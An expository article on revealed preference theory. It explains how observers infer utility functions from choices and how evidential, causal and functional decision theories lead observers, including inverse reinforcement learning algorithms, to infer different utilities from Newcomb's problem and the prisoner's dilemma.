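# Revealed preference for agents with non-causal decision theories: inferring utility functions from choices

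## Choice, utility and three decision theories

Revealed preference is a method, first developed in economics, for inferring what an agent prefers from what it chooses out of known sets of options. A shopper who buys pears when apples cost the same gives some evidence that she prefers pears. With data on enough purchases, an economist can often write down a utility function for her, which assigns numbers to outcomes to measure how much she values them. The inference also requires an assumption about how the agent's beliefs and values lead to a choice, usually that it picks whatever will have the best effects. But an agent might choose differently, and some philosophers hold that it should also weigh what its choice is evidence for, or what follows from others having predicted that choice. An observer who applies the usual assumption to such an agent may credit it with values it does not have.

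### From choices to a ranking

Paul Samuelson proposed the revealed preference method in 1938. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), he described earlier utility theory as close to an empty truth. Economists claimed that people maximise their utility, but when pressed to define it, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson wanted to know which observations of prices and purchases would refute the claim.

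Two purchases can be enough to rule out every utility function that rises with the amount of each good. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears when she could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears for $8. A week later the prices have swapped, and she spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 pears, although the first basket would now cost only $8. If her tastes have stayed the same, no such function fits both purchases.

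The general rule behind the example is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which an agent that chooses x when y is available does not choose y when x is available. This version does not allow for ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives one that does: if x is an acceptable choice from some set containing y, then x is also acceptable whenever x is available and y is acceptable.

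Schenone (2023) states that when an agent's choices satisfy the axiom, revealed preference is complete and transitive, and it rationalises the choices. The observer can then rank all the options without gaps or cycles, and the agent's choices match those of someone who always takes the top-ranked option available. This result assumes that the observer has seen choices from small sets, including pairs and triples. Shoppers choose within budgets instead, and their choices can form a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) without directly reversing any pair, so the axiom does not rule it out. Samuelson conjectured that a stronger condition would solve this problem but could not prove it. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950, and his strong axiom excludes cycles of any length. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) recounts that in 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility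 function from a finite set of choices.

### From a ranking to numbers

All this yields only a ranking. A utility function that represents only a ranking is called ordinal, and it shows which outcomes are better but not by how much. Any other numbers in the same order represent the ranking equally well, so averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example. One coin toss is between outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first toss averages 3 and the second 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second toss's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

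Cardinal utility also represents the relative size of the gaps between outcomes. To measure gaps, the observer needs choices that involve risk. Frank Ramsey saw this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler method in 1944. The encyclopedia illustrates it with three holidays, which the agent ranks with Amsterdam at the bottom, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff at the top. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. Then offer the agent a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. The expected utility of the lottery is

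p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Suppose the agent takes Bangkok when p is 0.7 and the lottery when p is 0.8. If it ranks lotteries by expected utility, its utility for Bangkok lies somewhere between those two figures. Further offers narrow the bracket. If the agent turns out to be indifferent at p = 0.75, then Bangkok has utility 0.75. (A single choice cannot show indifference, since an indifferent agent still has to take something, so in practice the observer works with the bracket.)

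If the observer had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, the same indifference would have put Bangkok at 4. The new scale is 4u + 1, an affine transformation of the old one. Such a transformation has the form au + b, with a above 0, and changes only the zero and the unit. It preserves ratios of utility differences. On both scales, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok (0.25 against 0.75, and 1 against 3). The agent's choices determine that ratio but not the zero or the unit, so they cannot show whether Cardiff gives one person more utility than it gives another.

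This method uses the principle of expected utility in reverse, as Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains. The observer works out the agent's desires from its choices, whereas the principle is ordinarily used to work out the best choice from beliefs and desires. The method requires that the agent rank lotteries by expected utility and believe the stated chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved which conditions on an agent's preferences guarantee that the method assigns consistent numbers. In the holiday lottery, the agent's choice also neither causes nor is evidence about the draw that settles the outcome, and no one has predicted the choice. This is called act-state independence, where the "state" is whatever fact decides which outcome an act leads to.

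Econometricians call a quantity identified if no two different values of it would produce the same choice data. Riskless choices alone do not identify the utility of Bangkok, because 0.1 and 0.9 both put it between Amsterdam and Cardiff and so lead to the same choices. More data of this kind would not help. Choices among lotteries do identify it, provided that the observer has fixed a zero and a unit and that the agent maximises expected utility.

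### What the observer does not see

That proviso is easy to grant for holidays, but it covers a good deal. A choice has three inputs: what the agent believes, what it values, and its decision rule, the way it turns beliefs and utilities into a choice. Write P for the beliefs, u for the utilities and D for the rule. Then

choice = D(P, u, options),

and the observer sees the options and the choice. P, u and D are all out of sight.

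Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma that shows how an observer who is wrong about P can infer the wrong u. Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, believing it to be avocado cream. An observer who assumes that Sam knew what was on the spoon will infer that Sam likes eating large amounts of wasabi, and will make poor predictions about what Sam will eat next. The theory of consumer demand can leave beliefs out because, as Beck notes, its models usually assume that people have all the relevant information about their options. The lottery method similarly tries to leave only u to be inferred. The experimenter announces the chances, which is meant to settle P, and assumes expected utility, which is meant to settle D.

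Some economists, including Faruk Gul, Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Ken Binmore, would object to talk of hidden inputs. They hold that preferences are patterns in choice and that economics should not concern itself with the mental causes behind them. Beck disagrees, as most philosophers of economics have done, partly because of cases like Sam's. If preferences were simply choices, information about choices would be enough to identify them, and it is not. The inference problem arises on either view. Someone who regards a utility function as a summary of behaviour still wants the summary to be accurate in new situations, and a summary based on the wrong beliefs or the wrong decision rule will not be.

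### Three versions of expected utility

An observer who knows that an agent maximises expected utility still does not know its decision rule, because expected utility can be computed in more than one way. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write three decision theories in a common form. For each act a, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome o by a probability and adds up the products, then performs the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability they use.

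In evidential decision theory (EDT) it is the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act:

EDT: choose a to maximise Σ P(o | a) · u(o).

An EDT agent chooses the act it would most prefer to learn it had performed. To evaluate an act a, it uses the probability of each outcome conditional on performing a, so every correlation between the act and an outcome counts, whether or not it is causal.

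In causal decision theory (CDT) the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause:

CDT: choose a to maximise Σ P(o | do(a)) · u(o).

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To work out P(o | do(a)), the agent sets its act to a in its model of the world, updates everything that the act causes, and leaves the rest unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how this differs from P(o | a) with a choice between picking up a $1 bill and a $100 bill. P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given that the agent takes the $1 bill, and if she does take it, she probably has a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. P(o | do(a)) is the probability of an outcome if she were to take the $1 bill in the world as she believes it to be, where she would just be poorer.

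Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. An FDT agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted:

FDT: choose a to maximise Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(o).

An FDT agent intervenes on a variable in its model that represents the output of its decision procedure, and the physical act is only one of the things that change with that output. The graph G represents logical as well as causal dependence. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same sum. On this view, a good prediction of an agent's choice depends on the agent's decision procedure in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no one yet has a satisfactory method for working out G from observation and experiment, and they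 call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. It is also a problem for an observer, who can't predict what an FDT agent will do without the graph.

The three sums agree in everyday decisions. They agree whenever the act correlates with other things only because it causes them, as in the choice between Bangkok and the holiday lottery. They can differ when someone has predicted the act.

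### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an open box that contains $1,000 and a closed box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and put $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The forecast is correct with probability q, whichever choice the agent makes. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the closed box.

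Let utility be linear in money, with one unit to the dollar. An EDT agent reasons that if it one-boxes, the closed box is full with probability q, and that if it two-boxes, the closed box is full with probability 1 − q. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q. Two-boxing is worth 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000, because the $1,000 comes in either way. One-boxing is the better of the two when

1,000,000q > 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000,

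that is, when 2,000,000q > 1,001,000, or q > 0.5005. The predictor need only be slightly better than a coin. At q = 0.99, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use, the totals are $990,000 and $11,000.

A CDT agent assigns the same probability p to the closed box being full whichever act it considers, because neither act affects the contents. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the agent takes both boxes whatever the values of p and q.

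For an FDT agent, the forecast varies with the output of the decision procedure, so the probability of a full box is q if the procedure yields one-boxing and 1 − q if it yields two-boxing. The calculation and the threshold are the same as for EDT.

| Agent | Value of one-boxing ($) | Value of two-boxing ($) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 | Two-box for every q |
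| EDT | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000 | One-box if q > 0.5005 |
| FDT | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000 | One-box if q > 0.5005 |

Newcomb's problem therefore doesn't distinguish an EDT agent from an FDT agent, but the smoking lesion problem does. In this problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A standard EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent who enjoys smoking smokes. An FDT agent who enjoys smoking does too, because the lesion neither runs nor predicts the agent's decision procedure.

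Two-boxing does not prove that an agent follows CDT. An EDT agent who is certain that it will two-box cannot calculate the value of one-boxing, because a probability conditional on an act with probability zero is undefined. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey also developed refinements of EDT on which the agent takes both boxes and smokes.

To infer an agent's utilities, an observer needs to know how the agent's choice depends on them, and this varies with the decision theory. The observer doesn't need to settle which choice is rational, which philosophers still dispute. The threshold of 0.5005 assumes that utility is linear in money. For an EDT or FDT agent whose utility is the square root of its winnings, the threshold is about 0.508, so the value of q at which such an agent switches is some evidence of how it values money. A CDT agent has no such threshold, because it takes both boxes at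 every q as long as it prefers more money to less.

Suppose an observer knows q and the rule for filling the boxes, but not how the agent decides. The observer sees the agent take only the closed box and leave the $1,000. What does one-boxing show about the agent's utilities?

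## Describing what the agent chose

Observers who see the same agent one-box can infer different utilities, depending on how they describe the outcomes and which decision rule they assume. One observer might describe the outcomes as amounts of money and assume CDT. Another might also assume CDT but count "getting $1,000,000 by one-boxing" as a different outcome from getting $1,000,000 some other way. A third might describe the outcomes as amounts of money but reject CDT.

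### Three ways to fit a one-boxer

Start with CDT and money. The possible outcomes are $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Let p be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that the closed box is full. One-boxing is worth p·u(1,000,000) + (1 − p)·u(0), and two-boxing is worth p·u(1,001,000) + (1 − p)·u(1,000). Two-boxing is therefore better by

p[u(1,001,000) − u(1,000,000)] + (1 − p)[u(1,000) − u(0)].

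If u increases with money, both brackets are positive. The weights p and 1 − p cannot both be zero, so the whole sum is positive for every p from 0 to 1, and a CDT agent takes both boxes. This holds however good the agent thinks the predictor is and whatever the shape of its utility function, as long as more money is better. To fit a one-boxer, the observer has to make at least one bracket zero or negative. In other words, the agent must not want an extra $1,000, either when it would otherwise have nothing or when it would otherwise have a million. (The observer could instead suppose that the agent thinks its choice changes what is in the box. But in the standard problem the agent understands the rules.)

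Now suppose the outcome includes the act. The agent values money linearly and also gets b dollars' worth of satisfaction from taking only one box. If it follows CDT, it values one-boxing at 1,000,000p + b and two-boxing at 1,000,000p + 1,000, so it one-boxes whenever b is more than 1,000. Some people may find it greedy to take both boxes and be willing to give up $1,000 to avoid it.

The remaining approach keeps the money and changes the rule. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent one-boxes when

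0.99[u(1,000,000) − u(1,000)] > 0.01[u(1,001,000) − u(0)].

For an EDT agent to one-box, the gain in utility from $1,000 to $1,000,000 must be more than 1/99 of the difference in utility between the worst and best outcomes. Linear and square-root utility functions both meet this condition easily. An observer who assumes EDT therefore learns little from one-boxing, except that $1,000 is far from enough to satisfy the agent. The same condition holds for FDT.

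| What the observer assumes | What one-boxing at q = 0.99 then shows |
|---|---|
| CDT, with outcomes as amounts of money | The agent does not want an extra $1,000, at one level of winnings or the other |
| CDT, with the act as part of the outcome | Having one-boxed is worth more than $1,000 to the agent |
| EDT or FDT, with outcomes as amounts of money | Going from $1,000 to $1,000,000 is worth more than 1/99 of the range from $0 to $1,001,000 |

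### What a learning algorithm would infer

Computer scientists automate this kind of inference with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes behaviour and tries to recover the reward function behind it, which here does the same job as a utility function. A simple algorithm might keep every reward function under which the agent's action was the best one available, and evaluate actions by their effects, as CDT does. Its designers may never have thought of this way of evaluating actions as an assumption about decision theory.

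If the only actions are one-boxing and two-boxing, the algorithm correctly infers that a two-boxer likes money. For a one-boxer, it rejects every utility function that increases with money and keeps the negative of the true one. If utility is minus the number of dollars, one-boxing is worth −1,000,000p and two-boxing −1,000,000p − 1,000, so one-boxing has the higher utility. A system that used this function to act for the agent would give the agent's money away.

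Adding a third action, "do nothing", excludes the reversed function, because an agent that wanted as little money as possible would do nothing rather than risk finding $1,000,000 in the closed box. The true function is still excluded, because CDT ranks two-boxing above one-boxing for anyone who likes money. The remaining functions are odd. One assigns 0 to $0, −1 to $1,000, 100 to $1,000,000 and 99 to $1,001,000. Doing nothing is then worth 0, one-boxing 100p and two-boxing 100p − 1, so one-boxing is best for any p above 0. An agent with this function wants a million dollars and slightly dislikes the extra thousand. The algorithm would therefore predict that the agent will turn down $1,000 when there is no predictor, but an EDT or FDT agent that likes money would take it.

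The obvious repairs all have problems. One-boxers do end up richer in the long run, but the algorithm compares the actions available after the predictor has filled the box, when two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The algorithm could instead treat the agent as choosing whether to become the kind of agent that one-boxes. This more or less assumes FDT, so it gives the right answer for FDT agents but goes wrong for CDT agents. When a money-loving CDT agent takes both boxes at q = 0.99, the algorithm has to reverse the inequality above. If each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, the step from $1,000 to $1,000,000 can then be worth at most about 1% as much as the first $1,000. The algorithm would infer that the agent likes money but barely values any beyond the first $1,000.

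Learning the decision rule along with the rewards would avoid both mistakes, but it is also a hard problem. Reading the agent's internal evaluations of its options is close to assuming access to what the algorithm is trying to learn. The algorithm could instead use only simple choices with no predictor. These would show that the agent likes money, but it is unclear whether they could capture everything else it values. Averaging over many situations helps only if problems like Newcomb's make up a small share of them. An agent that knows it is being observed may also take the algorithm into account when it chooses.

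This is ordinary misspecification and has little to do with Newcomb's problem in particular. The observer has a wrong model of how the agent chooses and so infers the wrong utilities. People tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, for example, and an observer who doesn't know this might infer that they enjoy missing deadlines. The difficulty is general, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that observing an agent of unknown rationality in more environments cannot resolve it. The Newcomb case does differ in one way. People who miss deadlines had a false belief about how long the work would take, and the observer could have found this out by asking them. A one-boxer can be right about the predictor, the boxes and the rules, so better information about its beliefs would not correct the observer's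 mistake.

### Finer outcomes

Including the act in the outcome lets CDT fit the agent's choice with one extra number, b, but no single b fits once the observer varies the predictor's accuracy. If the open box contains s dollars instead of $1,000, the same calculation as before shows that an EDT agent with linear utility one-boxes when s < 1,000,000(2q − 1). The agent will leave behind up to $980,000 if the predictor is right 99% of the time, up to $200,000 if it is right 60% of the time, and nothing if it does no better than chance. To explain these choices with CDT, the observer needs b to be $980,000, then $200,000, then zero. A person who simply disliked being greedy would have the same b throughout and would still one-box when the predictor was guessing.

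The observer can again make CDT fit the agent's choices by describing the outcomes in more detail, for instance as "getting the money by one-boxing against a predictor who is right 99% of the time". But that outcome occurs only with a predictor of that accuracy, so its utility does not help predict what the agent will do when the predictor's accuracy is different.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Objects of revealed preference* illustrates the problem with someone who is offered an apple or a banana and takes the apple. She may prefer apples, but she may also want to leave the banana for somebody else, like to take whatever is on the left, or have a taste for apples on Monday afternoons in Paris. An observer who does not want to prejudge what people care about has to describe the options in great detail. No option then appears in two different choices, so the method fails. The weak axiom also becomes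 impossible to violate, because a violation requires the same pair of options to appear at least twice. Samuelson wanted a theory of choice that observations could refute, but no observation can refute it when the options are described in this much detail.

Economists usually respond by restricting what people may value, often to bundles of commodities. Schwarz objects that real people care about other things, so the resulting utility functions often misrepresent them, and he says he knows of no good solution. Ken Binmore, who defends a revealed preference reading of game theory, concedes a version of the problem for backward induction, the method of solving a game by reasoning from the last move to the first. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen 2011) quotes him as granting that if theorists may fill in the payoffs after the game is played, anything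 the players do in a finite game of perfect information will fit backward induction.

So the observer needs a rule for when two outcomes count as different. Johanna Thoma offers one as part of a compromise. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) argues that economists must consult an agent's beliefs to describe its options but can still treat its preferences as patterns in behaviour. Beck quotes two conditions from her work. The description should be consistent with what the agent believes about its actions and their consequences, and it should include a feature of the situation if believing it was there would change the agent's choice. Beck replies that a feature usually changes someone's choice because they care about it, so Thoma's observer would in effect be using information about the agent's motives.

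A one-boxer does not fit well with either Thoma's or Beck's account. An EDT agent takes both boxes when there is no predictor, so Thoma's second condition puts the predictor into the description of the options. Leaving $1,000 behind then counts as a different option when a predictor is present, and the observer can no longer apply what the agent's everyday choices showed about how it values money. Beck's explanation does not fit because the agent does not care about the predictor. It cares about money, and the predictor makes its act evidence about how much money it will get.

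### From acts to options

Even with the outcomes settled, the observer sees only a concrete act, such as a hand picking up a box. To calculate its expected utility, the observer has to say what the act would lead to in each possible state of the world. The statistician Leonard Savage modelled an option as a function from states to outcomes. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, illustrates this with someone who finds a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. Eating it is the function that leads to a pleasant snack if it is a blueberry and to poisoning if it is a tutsan berry. If the berry is a blueberry, the act can also be described as eating a blueberry, but that is the wrong description for calculating expected utility. The probability of poisoning given that one eats a blueberry is close to zero, so the calculation would favour eating the berry even for someone who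 was nearly sure it was poisonous.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, raised a worry like the one about Sam and the wasabi. A person who prefers apples to bananas may take the banana because she thinks the apple is wax. Thoma's first condition is meant to deal with such cases, but in *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz doubts that it does. Suppose you know that one cup contains water and the other petrol, but you mix them up and take the petrol. The description "taking petrol or taking water" seems consistent with your beliefs about what is on offer, yet it would be absurd to infer that you prefer petrol. Schwarz also points out that you might merely suspect that the apple is wax. Your choice will then depend on how strongly you suspect it and how bad a wax apple would be, which a condition about plain belief does not capture. Savage's functions capture this dependence because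 the agent assigns a probability to the state in which the apple is wax.

But the observer still has to work out which function goes with which act. For example, the function that yields an apple if the object is an apple and a banana if it is wax is well defined, but it is not one of the person's options. Schwarz argues that to explain why, the observer needs a description of the act that could be true in every state, such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple". The observer can then work out what the act would bring about in each state. No act with such a description would yield an apple in one state and a banana in the other.

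The choice of states matters as much, and in Newcomb's problem it can determine which decision theory the agent appears to follow. The observer could define the states by what the closed box contains or by whether the forecast is right.

| Act | Box full | Box empty | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

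If the states are the contents of the box, two-boxing pays more in both. If the states are whether the forecast is right, and it is right with probability 0.99, the expected payoffs are the ones EDT gives, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. An observer who drew up only the right-hand half of the table would see an ordinary maximiser of expected utility who likes money. CDT does not allow the second choice of states. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the agent's act determines whether the forecast was right, so the agent cannot hold the forecast's correctness fixed while it compares acts.

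The philosopher David Lewis, who defended CDT, defined a state as a complete account of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. An observer who follows Lewis will use the contents of the box as the states, and so will build CDT into the table before seeing any choices. Schwarz notes another difficulty with the definition. Lewis's states in effect specify which outcome each option would lead to, so defining an option by its outcome in each state would be circular. He suggests using two notions of an option. Descriptions such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple" help define the states, and the agent's preferences are then over the resulting functions from states to outcomes. The preferences can't be over the descriptions themselves, because how much someone wants the thing that looks like an apple varies with the situation even when her tastes don't.

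Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, whereas Savage's treats acts as functions from states to outcomes. Jeffrey's theory can therefore take account of probabilistic connections between an act and a state. Schwarz adopts this framework partly because Newcomb's problem is hard to treat satisfactorily without such connections. The observer must still decide which proposition the agent is choosing to make true. For an FDT agent, "I take one box" is arguably too narrow, because the agent evaluates the output of its decision procedure.

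Sometimes no description of the agent's options works. Suppose you think there is a small chance that your arms have just become paralysed. A sensible calculation has to include that possibility, even though in that state you cannot take the apple, or even the thing that looks like one. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz proposes giving the model a special set of option propositions that correspond to the agent's possible decisions without describing them. This may work as a model of deliberation, but an observer could no longer identify the objects of choice from the agent's movements.

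### Can a cooperator be in a prisoner's dilemma?

Economists and philosophers have had much the same argument about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately, without knowing each other's choice. In Lehtinen's version, Adam and Eve each choose either Dove (the cooperative strategy) or Hawk. The first number in each cell is Adam's payoff.

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
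|---|---|---|
| Adam plays Dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Adam plays Hawk | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Eve does, Adam gets one more by playing Hawk than by playing Dove, and the same is true for Eve. But both do better if both play Dove than if both play Hawk. If Eve plays Dove with probability p, then Hawk is worth 2p + 2 to Adam and Dove is worth 2p + 1. Lehtinen takes this to show that anyone who maximises expected utility will play Hawk.

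The calculation uses the same p for both of Adam's strategies, as a CDT agent would. Suppose Adam instead follows EDT and thinks that Eve will make the same choice as he does with probability r, perhaps because they are very alike. Then Dove is worth 3r + 1(1 − r) = 2r + 1, and Hawk is worth 2r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 2r. He plays Dove if r is above 0.75.

If Adam does play Dove, Binmore's view is that he was not in a prisoner's dilemma. In passages that Lehtinen quotes, Binmore explains how a theorist should fill in the table. Ask what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. If he would choose Hawk, give that outcome the larger number. Then ask what he would do if he knew that she had chosen Hawk, and fill in the other column in the same way. The numbers record Adam's choices, so Binmore thinks it is nonsense to say that he chooses Hawk because it has a higher payoff. Since Adam would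 choose Hawk in both cases, he will also choose it when he doesn't know what Eve has done, provided that he is consistent. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the game trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious. His mother used to ask him what would happen if everybody behaved as he did, and he would silently reply that he was not everybody. (Some players may nonetheless reason as she did, and they pose a separate problem for an observer.)

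Binmore's position is a form of behaviourism, in the sense used by Dietrich and List (2012) in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. The rival view, mentalism, is that preferences and beliefs are as real as unobservable entities in physics, such as electrons.

For an EDT agent, Binmore's procedure does not lead to his conclusion. If Adam learns that Eve has played Dove, he plays Hawk, because his choice is no longer evidence about hers and Hawk gives him 4 rather than 3. If he learns that she has played Hawk, he also plays Hawk. From these choices, the theorist assigns him the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. But if Adam learns nothing about Eve's choice and r is 0.9, Dove is worth 2.8 to him and Hawk 2.2, so he plays Dove. He therefore cooperates in what is, by Binmore's own method, a prisoner's dilemma. Binmore can call him inconsistent, but that relies on the principle that someone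 who would make the same choice whichever fact he learned should also make it without learning either. This principle does not follow from a definition of payoffs, and it does not hold under EDT when the choice is itself evidence about the fact.

Lehtinen agrees that players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma should play Hawk, but he also objects to Binmore's analysis. He argues that a player who knows what the other has done is in a different situation from one who does not, so Binmore has changed the game in order to analyse it. And if hypothetical choices of this kind are admissible, one could just as well ask Adam to choose between both playing Dove and both playing Hawk, and he would choose for both to play Dove. Lehtinen allows that payoffs can describe what players would choose outside the game. But predicting play from those payoffs would then require a further assumption about how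 people play, and someone who violated that assumption could play Dove in a genuine prisoner's dilemma.

He also shows that an observer who infers preferences directly from moves can go badly wrong. In one of his examples, player 1 moves left or right, and player 2 then picks the final outcome. If player 1 moves right, player 2 can choose an outcome worth 3 to player 1 or one worth nothing, and will choose the one worth nothing because player 2 prefers it. If player 1 moves left, player 2 will choose an outcome worth 2 to player 1. So player 1 moves left. Player 1 would have preferred the outcome worth 3 but knew that player 2 would not choose it, so an observer who concluded that player 1 likes the outcome worth 2 best would be mistaken.

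Some preferences never show up in choices. Lehtinen borrows an example from Hausman in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who then accepts or refuses. Darcy would much rather she accepted, but no choice of his could reveal this, because the decision is hers. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders mistook a reasonable concern that theories should be testable for a ban on subjective states. In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, Hausman (2015) makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs represent each player as better off when the other cooperates, but neither player can choose whether the other does. For Hausman, preferences are overall comparative evaluations that explain choices only in combination with beliefs.

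Amartya Sen had already used the prisoner's dilemma against revealed preference. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen 1973), he argued that if two prisoners both act as if their preferences were more cooperative than they are, both will end up better off by their real preferences. Their choices would then be a poor guide to their preferences. According to Lehtinen, Binmore responds to Sen's arguments about sympathy and commitment by saying that the theorist should include all such motives in the payoffs before the analysis begins.

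For a behaviourist, the observer of a one-boxer should record that it chose one-boxing over two-boxing and adjust the payoffs to match. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the agent "really" wanted the $1,000, so the observer can't be wrong about it. But Binmore also expects a utility function to predict what people do in other situations. About half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and he criticises economists who explain this with utility functions that include the welfare of others. He says people's behaviour changes as they gain experience, so a function fitted to a beginner fails to predict how the same person will play later, let alone in other games. The same criticism applies to explaining one-boxing with a utility bonus that has to change whenever the predictor's accuracy does. A behaviourist who wants predictions has reason to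 prefer stable utilities for money and a different decision rule, if only because they summarise the behaviour better.

Sen and Hausman can say that the one-boxer values money as much as anyone and that a cooperator may have been in a prisoner's dilemma after all. An observer who accepts their view can look for evidence of the agent's values in its other choices, or in what it says. But Hausman's account connects preference to choice through belief, and a one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree on the predictor's accuracy, know that the contents of the box are already fixed and want money equally, yet still choose differently. A mentalist can treat the decision rule as a further fact about the agent, but the observer still has to find out which rule the agent uses.

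One experiment will not normally reveal both an agent's values and its decision rule. Lehtinen discusses ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. In a series of these experiments run by Henrich and colleagues, the players did not do what game theory predicts for people who care only about their own winnings. An observer who assumes that the theory of play is right can use the deviations to measure how far the players' payoffs differ from the money. An observer who assumes instead that the payoffs are the money can use the same results to test the theory. Lehtinen points out that a single set of results cannot do both, because measuring the payoffs presupposes that the theory is correct.

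## What the representation theorems let an observer recover

A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, some utility function (and usually some probability function) describes them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which the holiday lottery relies on, takes the probabilities as given. Other theorems recover both the agent's beliefs and its utilities, sometimes from a ranking alone. But to use one of these theorems, the observer has to assume a particular version of expected utility and know how the agent would rank many things that nobody could offer it.

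### Savage's ranking of acts

In Savage's 1954 theorem, the agent ranks acts, which are functions from states to outcomes. In *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, Samet and Schmeidler (2022) retell his example of a cook who has broken five eggs into a bowl and doesn't know whether the sixth is good or rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

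Savage's axioms require the agent's ranking of acts to be complete and transitive. The agent must compare two acts only by the states in which their outcomes differ (the sure-thing principle). Its preferences among outcomes must not vary with the state. If it would rather bet on one event than on another, it must do so whatever the prize. It must strictly prefer at least one act to another. Finally, the states must divide into events so small that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference.

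Exactly one probability function then fits the ranking, together with a utility function that is unique up to an affine transformation. The observer infers the probabilities from bets. If the cook prefers a bet that pays $10 if the egg is rotten to one that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads, she thinks the egg is more likely than not to be rotten. An observer who knows how likely she thinks each state is can treat acts as lotteries and measure her utilities as in the holiday example.

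Savage's formula uses the same state probabilities for every act, so it requires act-state independence and does not fit an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce, 1999) describes how Allan Gibbard used Savage's theorem to support CDT. Gibbard added the conditions that the agent is certain its act would make no difference to the state, and certain that each state settles everything it cares about for each act. Under these conditions, the expected utilities from Savage's theorem are the ones CDT uses.

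A one-boxer who likes money violates Savage's axioms if the states are the contents of the closed box. It would take both boxes if it knew the contents, whatever they were, so the axioms require it to take both when it doesn't know.

Very little of Savage's ranking could show up in choices. The agent has to rank every function from states to outcomes, including one that yields a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin toss determines the weather, so the agent has to imagine a causally impossible offer. Samet and Schmeidler add that even when the acts are possible, an experimenter can't arrange a choice between exactly two of them for every pair. They also point out that the observer has to guess the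 outcomes before starting, because a cook's choices about the egg don't reveal which consequences matter to her.

### Trading probability against utility

Savage's probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving $100 if she falls ill next year and receiving $100 if she stays healthy. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she thinks illness and health equally likely. But she may think illness twice as likely as health and get half as much utility from the $100 when she is ill.

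| What the observer assumes | Probability of illness | Probability of health | Utility of $100 if ill | Utility of $100 if healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money is worth the same in both states | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
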